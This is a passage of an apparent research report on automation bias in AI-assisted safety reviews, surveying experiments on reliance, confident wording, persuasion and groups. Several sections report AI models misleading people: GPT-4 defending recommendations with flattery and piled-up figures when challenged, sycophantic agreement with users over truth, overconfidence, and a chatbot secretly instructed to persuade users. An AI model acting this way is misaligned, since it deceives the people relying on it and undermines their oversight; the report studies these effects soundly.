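AI tools tend to list many generic hazards, which can weaken caution even though it seems safe, because each warning takes time to check. In the HAZOP test by Lee and colleagues, Gemini produced an average of 34.3 scenarios per worksheet. If between 19 and 37 percent were valid, each worksheet contained roughly 7 to 13 valid scenarios and 21 to 28 invalid ones. A group that went through all 34 in an hour would have less than two minutes for each. A serious hazard, such as a valve breaking without warning, might be hard to spot among the generic and duplicate entries.

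Alarm fatigue is a similar problem in control rooms and hospitals, where staff who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI-generated hazard lists have this effect on engineers. An important difference is that an alarm demands an immediate response, while a reviewer can return to a worksheet later. But if two-thirds of the rows have been worthless so far, a reviewer has a similar incentive to spend less time on the next one.

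A long list may also give false reassurance. If the assistant produces 150 entries and a sudden break is not among them, the group may assume that the tool considered it and ruled it out. A list of five hazards would make it more obvious that someone still has to look for missing ones.

### A hazard analysis of the tool itself

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that engineers use AI tools to analyse brakes and medical pumps without analysing the tools in the same way. They built an assistant for STPA and then applied STPA to this kind of tool, including the language model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer who can override those checks.

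An AI tool for hazard analysis can create hazards that a test of accuracy would miss. The software might send out a report that still contains known errors, or combine results from different versions of a model without recording the change. Someone might also tamper with the description of the system and so steer the whole analysis. Tetteh and colleagues derived 29 principles for the tool from these hazards. Eight govern the software, for example by requiring a record of every request to the model. The other 21 govern the analysis itself and include rules against invented facts and vague safety requirements.

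In a test with 20 prompts designed to provoke unsafe output, adding the 21 principles to the model's instructions raised its average safety score by 79 percent. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect. The sample is small, and a higher score doesn't show that the tool found more hazards.

The tool also tries to prevent gaps by creating four blank entries for every control action, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. However, the model itself first lists the controllers and actions. If it leaves out the relief valve, the software creates no entries for it, and the finished table will still look complete.

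Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered all eight software principles when they analysed the tool's design, while a weaker pair of models recovered three. The researchers detected the principles by matching words in the output, which shows that the stronger pair mentioned the right topics but doesn't show whether its analysis was sound. The result is still a reason to expect newer models to do better on the HAZOP test than the 2024 models did.

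### The tool's score and the group's decision

Nearly all of these tests grade what the tool wrote, but a plant acts on what the group decides after reading it. Tests that include an expert can be misleading too. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, used ChatGPT for risk analyses of industrial machines while an expert reviewed and corrected its work. The final results agreed completely with the reference answers. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. If an expert corrects the tool until the answer is right, the agreement reflects the expert's knowledge, so it doesn't show whether an engineer who was unsure of the answer would have noticed the tool's mistakes.

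## Experiments on individual reliance on automated advice

Psychologists can test whether people notice a tool's mistakes by deliberately giving them wrong advice. They began with cockpit alarms in the early 1990s, moved on to diagnostic software, and now run trials with language models. Doctors and pilots were the subjects in most of the experiments below, so applying the results to engineers takes some inference.

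### Students and pilots

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding comparison of people with and without an automated aid in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each spent a little over an hour on a simple flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map were always right.

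Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
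| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid often made both kinds of error but still did better overall. They did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent.

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If the students had relied on it just as much however often it failed, it would have reduced the total number of correct responses once it failed on about one event in five. That calculation counts every event equally. Safety reviewers can't do this, because filling in ten routine HAZOP rows correctly doesn't make up for missing the one about a valve that breaks without warning.

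Professional pilots made similar errors when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested them in simulated flights in *Automation Bias*. The experimenters reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all of them still shut the engine down when the warning system falsely reported a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Asking engineers whether they would check an assistant's draft may therefore reveal little about whether they do.

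*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which 75 percent of pilots shut down the wrong engine on the advice of an automated checklist, while 25 percent made that mistake with a paper one.

### Whether people look at the other evidence

A pilot who follows a false alarm may have ignored the other instruments, or may have read them and believed the computer anyway. The difference matters for the valve meeting, where the draft calls the leak steady but the readings in the same packet show that it has doubled. Putting the readings next to the claim might be enough if people don't look at them now, but it won't be enough if they look and still trust the draft.

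Skitka tested this with written scenarios that gave people both pieces of evidence at once. In one, 61 students imagined being the shift supervisor at a nuclear plant. Either the computer reported that the reactor was overheating and the gauges showed nothing wrong, or the reverse. The students knew how reliable each source was, and that an emergency shutdown could leave thousands of homes without power for hours.

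Participants showed no preference for the computer over the gauges. They preferred the shutdown, choosing it in about 68 percent of cases when the computer raised the alarm and 69 percent when the gauges did. This preference was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. Students in two similar studies, about an aircraft engine and a car, didn't favour the computer either. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they fail to check other sources.

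Skitka interprets the preference for a shutdown as a bias towards action, but in this scenario the action was also the protective choice, so caution would explain it equally well. Suppose a source that is right 80 percent of the time reports overheating and one that is right 90 percent of the time denies it. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand and the two sources err independently, the chance that the reactor is overheating is

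0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

A supervisor who shuts down at those odds is following INPO's rule, even though the more reliable source reports no problem. The car study also fits this reading. Students tended to pull over in a safe neighbourhood when either source reported engine trouble, but had no clear preference in a dangerous one, where stopping was also risky. None of the students had to pay for the shutdown or explain it to a plant manager, so real supervisors may be less willing to stop.

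Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never consult the evidence against a machine's advice from those who know about it and still defer to the machine. As an example of the second group, they cite the American crews who operated Patriot missiles in Iraq in 2003. The crews had noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong but still accepted its identification of friendly aircraft as targets, and three airmen died. However, those crews had very little time, while a review group has hours or weeks.

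### Doctors with diagnostic software

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran one of the largest experiments with working professionals. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians assessed two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

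| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with working alone (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased model was nearly four times the benefit from the standard one. Without explanations, the two effects would cancel out if about one prediction in five were as bad as the biased model's, which is almost the same break-even point as in the students' simulator. The match may be a coincidence, since the tasks and the errors were so different.

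Explanations improved the clinicians' performance under the biased model by only about 2 points, which was small enough to be chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding explanations raised it only to 88.5, which was not a significant change. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people.

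An image-based explanation gives a doctor little to verify. An AI assistant's written reasons are easier to check, because a reviewer can compare a statement such as "the leak is small and steady" with the leak readings. But someone has to make that comparison, and a drafted safety evaluation is still hard to verify. Romeo and Conti note that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify.

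The largest drops come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
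|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. By contrast, Jovchevski and colleagues note that experienced pilots in Mosier and colleagues' cockpit study were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Long experience with a dependable system may teach people that they rarely need to check it.

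The published comparison above from the mammogram study has no group that worked entirely without suggestions. A suggestion might be wrong because the image is difficult, in which case participants might have misread the image anyway. Jabbour and colleagues avoid much of this problem by measuring how the clinicians did alone.

### Trials with language models

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in an experiment with 758 business consultants. On a task that the language model handled badly, consultants who used it did 19 percentage points worse than those who didn't. The consultants' work is closer to a draft evaluation than reading a mammogram is, because it involves reading documents and recommending a course of action.

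Training doesn't seem to eliminate overreliance on AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors who know about AI are still vulnerable to automation bias when they can choose whether to use it. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI before they diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70 percent did. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the model's advice. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although some of its members never consulted the model.

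*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) reports a trial that came closer to ordinary work. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of them an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 62.3 percent of consultations without the assistant and 74.6 percent with it.

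Cusacovich and colleagues also looked at cases where the assistant was wrong. Doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who could not. The unaided doctors made the same mistakes because the cases were hard and misled both people and software. The assistant can therefore account for at most about 17 points of the agreement, and in a trial this small, that difference could be due to chance. (One author works for the company that makes the assistant.) A study that only counts how often people agree with wrong advice will overstate their reliance on it. The high rate among unaided doctors also supports Siddique's assumption that people and assistants share some blind spots, which would make the assistant less useful as an independent check.

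Some trials found benefits and no sign of harm. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites one in which GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy on a chest pain case from 47 to 65 percent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 percent for another, without introducing demographic bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes on real patients by doctors who had a chatbot's help and doctors who did not, and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but weaker evidence of how they would have handled a serious error, because the researchers hadn't planted any.

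A model newer than GPT-4o should give wrong advice less often, which would increase the average benefit, but people might not become better at rejecting the wrong advice that remains. The experimenters often planted the errors themselves, so those results depend on how people respond to a mistake, not on how often the model makes one. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that fluent, confident text could plausibly make automation bias worse than older aids did, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

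### Good advice that people ignore

People can also rely on a tool too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with the model scored a median of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model therefore failed to use most of its advantage.

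Some of the failure may have come from the questions the doctors chose to ask the model. But distrust is also common. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75 percent of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", in which people override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Jovchevski and colleagues note that it often occurs after people see the program make an error.

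Both tendencies could appear in the same review group. The system engineer might accept a draft that matches their memory of the repair history, while the shift manager might dismiss the assistant's warning about a broken valve because the assistant got a pipe number wrong last month. Experts who distrust the tool avoid its bad advice, but they also miss search results that could have stopped an unsafe decision.

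### Errors that favour running and errors that favour stopping

None of these results shows by itself that automated advice makes people less cautious. That depends on what the advice was and what people did with it. At the valve meeting, the possible errors would work as follows:

| What the assistant does | What the reader does | Decision moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a real hazard | Doesn't look for it | Running |
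| Calls a growing leak steady | Believes it despite the readings | Running |
| Reports a crack that isn't there | Believes it despite a clean scan | Stopping |
| Warns correctly about a broken valve elsewhere | Dismisses the warning | Running |
| Shows correctly that the wear is harmless | Dismisses the evidence | Stopping |

An omission error favours proceeding, because a group can't stop for a hazard it never considers. A commission error can favour either proceeding or stopping. In the cockpit, the pilots followed a false alarm and shut down an engine, which wasn't clearly the cautious choice because an aircraft is less safe with one engine fewer.

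A safety review probably catches false alarms more reliably than missed hazards. If the assistant reports a crack, somebody has to justify a $2 million shutdown, so the maintenance manager has a strong reason to ask for the scan. If the assistant fails to mention a valve that broke at another plant, reviewers have no claim to check. False reassurance falls between these cases, because the evidence against it may be in the review packet, but the people who want to keep the plant running have no motive to look for it. With the time available in a slow review, people may therefore correct many of the errors that favour stopping but leave more of those that favour running. None of the experiments above measured this, because participants had neither weeks to check the advice nor a financial stake in the answer.

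### From an hour in a simulator to months of review

Pilots have seconds to react to an alarm, but engineers may spend months on a licensing review. At a conference on probabilistic safety assessment in July 2026, Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, argued that slow review protects against some kinds of automation bias and creates others.

The protection comes partly from having enough time, since people under pressure rely more on quick judgments. Several layers of staff and managers also examine the same work, and each can catch errors the previous one missed. Finally, reviewers must write down their reasons, which forces them to engage with the evidence. Stein adds that this protection disappears if reviewers merely copy their reasons from the assistant.

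The new risks build up over months. Reviewers who find that a tool is usually right stop checking it and treat the lack of a warning as a sign that there is no problem. They hand over the dense parts of long submissions because reading them is tedious. They then lose the skill to work without the tool, so even a reviewer who suspects a mistake may be unable to find it. According to Stein, the greatest danger is a tool reliable enough to be trusted, because people would soon abandon an obviously bad one.

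Checking an assistant's findings seems worthwhile less often as the assistant becomes more accurate. If 95 percent of its findings are right, a reviewer who checks 20 of them has a 36 percent chance of finding no errors (0.95²⁰). That chance rises to 82 percent if 99 percent of the findings are right.

A more accurate tool can leave fewer undetected errors even if reviewers stop checking its findings. Suppose reviewers overlook 41 percent of a tool's errors, the share of unannounced events that Skitka's students missed. A tool that is wrong 5 percent of the time then leaves about two undetected errors in every 100 findings. If its successor is wrong 1 percent of the time, it leaves only one, even with no checking at all. Stein's concern is strongest if the remaining errors are the serious ones. That is possible, since models in the programming tests described earlier reliably caught textbook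 bugs but sometimes missed those that required specialist knowledge.

The experiments give Stein's argument partial support. Jabbour's clinicians deferred to the biased model without the usual time pressure of a hospital, so removing that pressure is not enough to prevent deference. Jovchevski and colleagues also point to automation bias in tasks such as reading heart traces, where people have only one thing to do. In the mammogram study, radiologists followed many wrong suggestions after just ten correct ones. This shows how quickly people come to trust a tool, but not whether their checking keeps declining over months, as Stein predicts.

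Evidence on loss of skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Researchers examined their detection rates in 2025, after AI had come into use. Medical Economics describes the result as a documented case of the decline that can follow when doctors rely on AI. The result fits Stein's prediction better than any laboratory experiment does, because it concerns experienced people doing their normal work. But a comparison over time can't easily separate a loss of skill from other changes at a clinic, such as a heavier workload or different patients.

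Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from working out how a valve could fail. An endoscopist practises it many times a week, while a system engineer might write only a few difficult evaluations a year. The engineer's skill could fade more slowly, because the assistant takes away fewer chances to practise, or faster, because the engineer had so few to begin with. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear reviews is limited and calls the paper anticipatory. Plants have only recently adopted assistants, so they could still record how well their engineers find hazards unaided before the tools become routine.

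## Experiments on confident wording and AI persuasion

The experiments on reliance mostly compared good advice with bad. Other researchers have varied the wording around a model's answer while keeping the answer the same, or have measured how much a model's arguments change the views of people who disagree. At the valve meeting, the draft could conclude in one sentence or three pages that the plant can run for eight more weeks, and the shift manager might then argue with it.

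### Sounding sure

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and, in most cases, an explanation. A language model also assigns its own answer a probability that researchers can read but users normally don't see.

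The table shows how well the model's probability and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones when the explanations had their usual wording. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model | Questions | Model's own probability | People who read its explanation |
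|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities predicted their errors fairly well, but people who read the explanations predicted those errors only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, these people also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and give a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with the length of the explanation, although long explanations didn't help readers spot errors. Readers scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

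A long explanation contains more reasons as well as more words, so its effect isn't purely stylistic. But a model can also fit its reasons to the tone. One question was about a moving cart that hits another and sticks to it, and the right answer was that both carts then have the same velocity. When GPT-3.5 had to sound sure, it supported this answer by explaining that velocity includes direction. When it had to sound unsure, it used the same fact as a reason for doubt, suggesting that the carts might be moving in different directions even though they were stuck together. An engineer who asks for a confident evaluation of the valve may also get reasons fitted to that tone.

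Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's probability. Readers were better at telling whether the model's answers were correct in these cases, but their own answers didn't improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted. Wording that matches the model's probability should be more useful in a safety review, because an engineer who reads "it is not certain that the leak is steady" can check the readings.

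Assistants may not express uncertainty unless asked. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that publicly available models were reluctant to do so even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked models to state their confidence, an average of 47 percent of the confident answers were wrong. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. But the cause of this overconfidence may persist. Zhou and colleagues examined the ratings that developers use in training and found that people mark down text that expresses uncertainty.

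Explanations can also raise readers' confidence much more than their accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a test in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

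In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether statements were true. Those who saw retrieved passages were more confident than those who saw a model's explanation, whether they were right or wrong. The nuclear search tools also provide retrieved passages, so a draft with citations may still make reviewers surer of a wrong conclusion.

However, a more polished style may add little. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several styles of explanation, including some meant to persuade and some that told a story, and found no evidence that style substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

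### The number of claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of human and AI persuaders, also found that emphatic wording mattered less than the amount of information. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. The human debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the policies, prepared for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

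| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13 to 14 |

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

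Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was inaccurate. The models used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, but neither difference explained why they were more persuasive. Deleting every "clearly" and "certainly" from the valve draft would therefore probably not make it much less persuasive.

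Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight, which is reasonable if the claims are true. A longer list is also more likely to contain the one argument that a reader finds convincing. In a safety review, for example, a failure rate might convince the risk analyst and a precedent might convince the licensing engineer. Or readers may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

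Engineers can check claims, which most participants had little reason to do during a 14-minute chat. But at two minutes per claim, checking 12 claims takes 24 minutes and checking 37 takes 74. The engineers could divide the work or check only the claims that the decision depends on. Otherwise, a draft with three times as many claims may be more convincing and less thoroughly checked.

Experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues show that persuasiveness is only weakly related to truth. Participants who heard arguments for a theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than did those who heard arguments against one. Reviewers' impressions of an assistant may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy. Later corrections did reverse the effect of the misleading arguments. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies, but an assistant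 would have little reason to refuse a request to justify eight more weeks of operation, which is ordinary engineering work.

### From voters to engineers

In the UK experiments, the models' lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). But these people had ordinary knowledge of public affairs, which is very different from an engineer's knowledge of a cooling system.

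In an article from Stetson University (2025), David Rand, who worked on the conspiracy experiments, refers to the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory about when expertise should matter more. Under this model, people who are willing and able to think about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, while others rely more on cues such as its length or source. The system engineer may be in the first group when reading about the valve and in the second when skimming an appendix on pipe stress at the end of a shift.

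The models' effect on opinions had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This is little reassurance at the valve meeting, because a change of mind that lasts an afternoon is enough to keep the plant running. It would be more reassuring in politics, where people have months to reconsider before they vote.

A further experiment tested actions as well as opinions, though the decision was much easier than whether to shut down a reactor. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI model raised it by 21 pence.

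There is also good reason to doubt that laboratory persuasion carries over to ordinary life. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it has not, despite strong experimental results, and *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) considers it unlikely to. A field experiment published in November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), supports them. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

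In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either secretly favoured it or gave a balanced view. The table lists the three results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions differ. The middle row is only roughly comparable with the other two because the topics and questions differed.

| What happened | Change in the intended direction |
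|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income | 0.034 |
| Assigned conversation about social media, with a hidden slant | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have moved 21 percent of votes and the hidden arguments about 1 percent, too few to distinguish from none. One reason the hidden arguments had so little effect is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added prompts about economic news, 40 percent of the people with the secretly instructed chatbot never saw it mention basic income. This can't be the whole explanation, because even if the entire effect came from the other 60 percent, it would average 0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.057 per person, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot was also limited to mentioning the policy in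 passing, at most once in a session.

A safety review removes the main obstacle, because the system engineer asks about the valve directly and six colleagues have to read the result. The social media test is therefore probably the closest of the three to such a review. Its participants had to discuss a set subject and didn't know that the assistant favoured one side, and about 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later. However, they had no instruments to consult and didn't risk losing a licence if they were wrong. These experiments make it plausible that a slanted draft would influence engineers, but they can't show by how much. Developers of nuclear assistants have no obvious reason to instruct them to favour keeping a plant running, so any slant would more likely come from a model's training or the engineer's request.

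### Arguing with the assistant

A reviewer who distrusts the draft may ask the assistant to defend it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study that suggests this is a poor check. Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues logged 4,339 prompts from employees of Boston Consulting Group, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 typically kept the recommendation and added more support for it. The researchers sorted its replies into three kinds of appeal:

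| Appeal | What GPT-4's replies contained |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Apologies that presented errors as minor; displays of detailed calculation; suggestions that the user had left out data |
| Logic | Further comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported the first answer |
| Emotion | Praise, agreement with the user's remarks, and "we" in place of "you" |

When a consultant first challenged the AI, it usually responded with more statistics. If the consultant persisted, it turned to apologies and flattery, and then to a wider mix of all three appeals. The UK experiments suggest that making more claims is more persuasive. If so, a sceptic who keeps asking for justification may receive the material most likely to change their mind.

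It is much less clear whether GPT-4's rhetoric changed the consultants' minds. Randazzo told Walsh that people end up persuaded or "beaten down enough" to accept the output, but Walsh gives no count of consultants who gave up a correct objection. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* states only that floods of data "could" lead users to override their judgment. The reported coding measures GPT-4's rhetoric. To measure its effect on decisions, researchers would have to compare people who challenged the model with similar people who checked the same answer elsewhere.

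The number of participants also differs between accounts. Walsh gives 72, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. Walsh's summary describes the 72 as consultants who tried to check the output, so they may be a subset of the 244. If so, about 70 percent didn't try to check it, and reviewers' failure to question the output would be a bigger problem than the model arguing back.

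Downes objects that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and he doubts that the business case had a correct answer. He points out that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor, and that a model should defend one that is right. The earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also worked on this study, partly answers his doubt about the business case, because it scored consultants' answers to such a case as right or wrong. It showed that GPT-4 led people to wrong answers, but not that arguing with it made wrong answers more likely.

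### Agreeing with whoever asks first

Other research has found nearly the opposite problem: sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with the user's views or wishes. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, cite work by Anthropic in which leading assistants sometimes favoured answers that matched a user's opinion over more truthful ones. Anthropic also found that the human ratings used in training can reward this. Ferrazzi and Smith also cite a Stanford study in which 11 models endorsed users' actions in personal conflicts substantially more often than people did, and users often preferred the more agreeable models.

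At a plant, sycophancy could make one person's wish look like two separate judgments. Suppose the maintenance manager tells the system engineer that the plant needs to run until the planned shutdown. The engineer types, "We intend to run for eight more weeks. Please draft the evaluation." The assistant returns three pages that support running, and the engineer puts them in the packet. The group now appears to have the manager's opinion and a separate technical analysis that agrees with it. But the manager's wish determined both conclusions, and the pages add no evidence if the assistant would have written the same ones about a cracked valve.

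The draft may also make the manager more certain. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which AI-written messages had the strongest effect on people who already supported the policy.

The order of events can explain why a model would agree so readily with a manager and yet resist 72 consultants. Lifshitz told Walsh that GPT-4 anchors on the user's first interaction, affirms the user, and becomes more persuasive when challenged. On this account, the opening request largely settles the conclusion, and later objections mostly change the tone. Even in the consultants study, GPT-4 agreed with the users' remarks while repeating its recommendation. At the valve meeting, the manager's wish would come first and the shift manager's doubt later, so the model's agreement with the first and its resistance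 to the second would both favour running. If the shift manager started a new conversation by writing that the leak was worrying, the same assistant might produce a good case for stopping.

However, models don't always hold their position. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-4o-mini abandoned correct answers after ordinary persuasive arguments and still answered incorrectly when the researchers repeated the original question. University of Arizona News' *Study* reports that research on seven models found that generative AI gives way to misinformed pressure and argument in conversation.

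The kind of challenge may explain the difference. The consultants often asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its answer, which invites a defence. In the examples with GPT-4o-mini, the other side argued for a specific wrong answer, which the model could adopt. This is a guess, because the studies used different models and tasks, and nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of challenge directly.

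If the guess is right, people who raise safety concerns are at a disadvantage. If the assistant warns about the valve that broke at another plant, the maintenance manager can reply that the broken valve had a manufacturing defect, and the assistant may withdraw the warning. The shift manager, who has only an unexplained change in the leak readings, can do little except ask the assistant to justify its reassurance, and it will respond with more reassurance.

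An assistant might also weaken an objection while helping someone write it. In *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, Saumure and Meyer asked people to write a message expressing an opinion, then showed them a ChatGPT revision that was either more positive or more negative. The revisions substantially changed people's final messages, and those who had started with a negative opinion resisted the revisions less. The participants were consumers writing everyday messages, and the researchers chose the direction of each revision. But an engineer who asks an assistant to make an objection sound more professional could receive a milder one, and the minutes would then understate the engineer's concern.

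## Experiments on groups

A slanted draft changes a safety decision only if the rest of the group accepts it. Seven people discuss the valve before the plant manager decides, partly so that colleagues can catch what one reader missed. Psychologists have studied group discussion since the 1960s, mostly with strangers and invented problems, and have found several ways it fails to catch such oversights. Most experiments that add a language model to the discussion date from the past two years.

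### Discussion strengthens the starting opinion

In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, gave management students a set of dilemmas about risk. In one, an engineer could keep a secure job or join a new company that might fail. Each student wrote down the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend taking the risk, and groups then discussed the same dilemmas until they agreed. The groups typically accepted a lower chance of success than their members had accepted alone. Psychologists called this the risky shift, but on some dilemmas groups became more cautious.

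In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leaned, a pattern called group polarization. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes their design, in which participants rated their opinions alone, discussed them until the group agreed, and then rated them alone again. French students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussion, and their dislike of Americans also grew. This more general pattern explains both of Stoner's results, because the groups moved further toward risk or caution, whichever their members already favoured.

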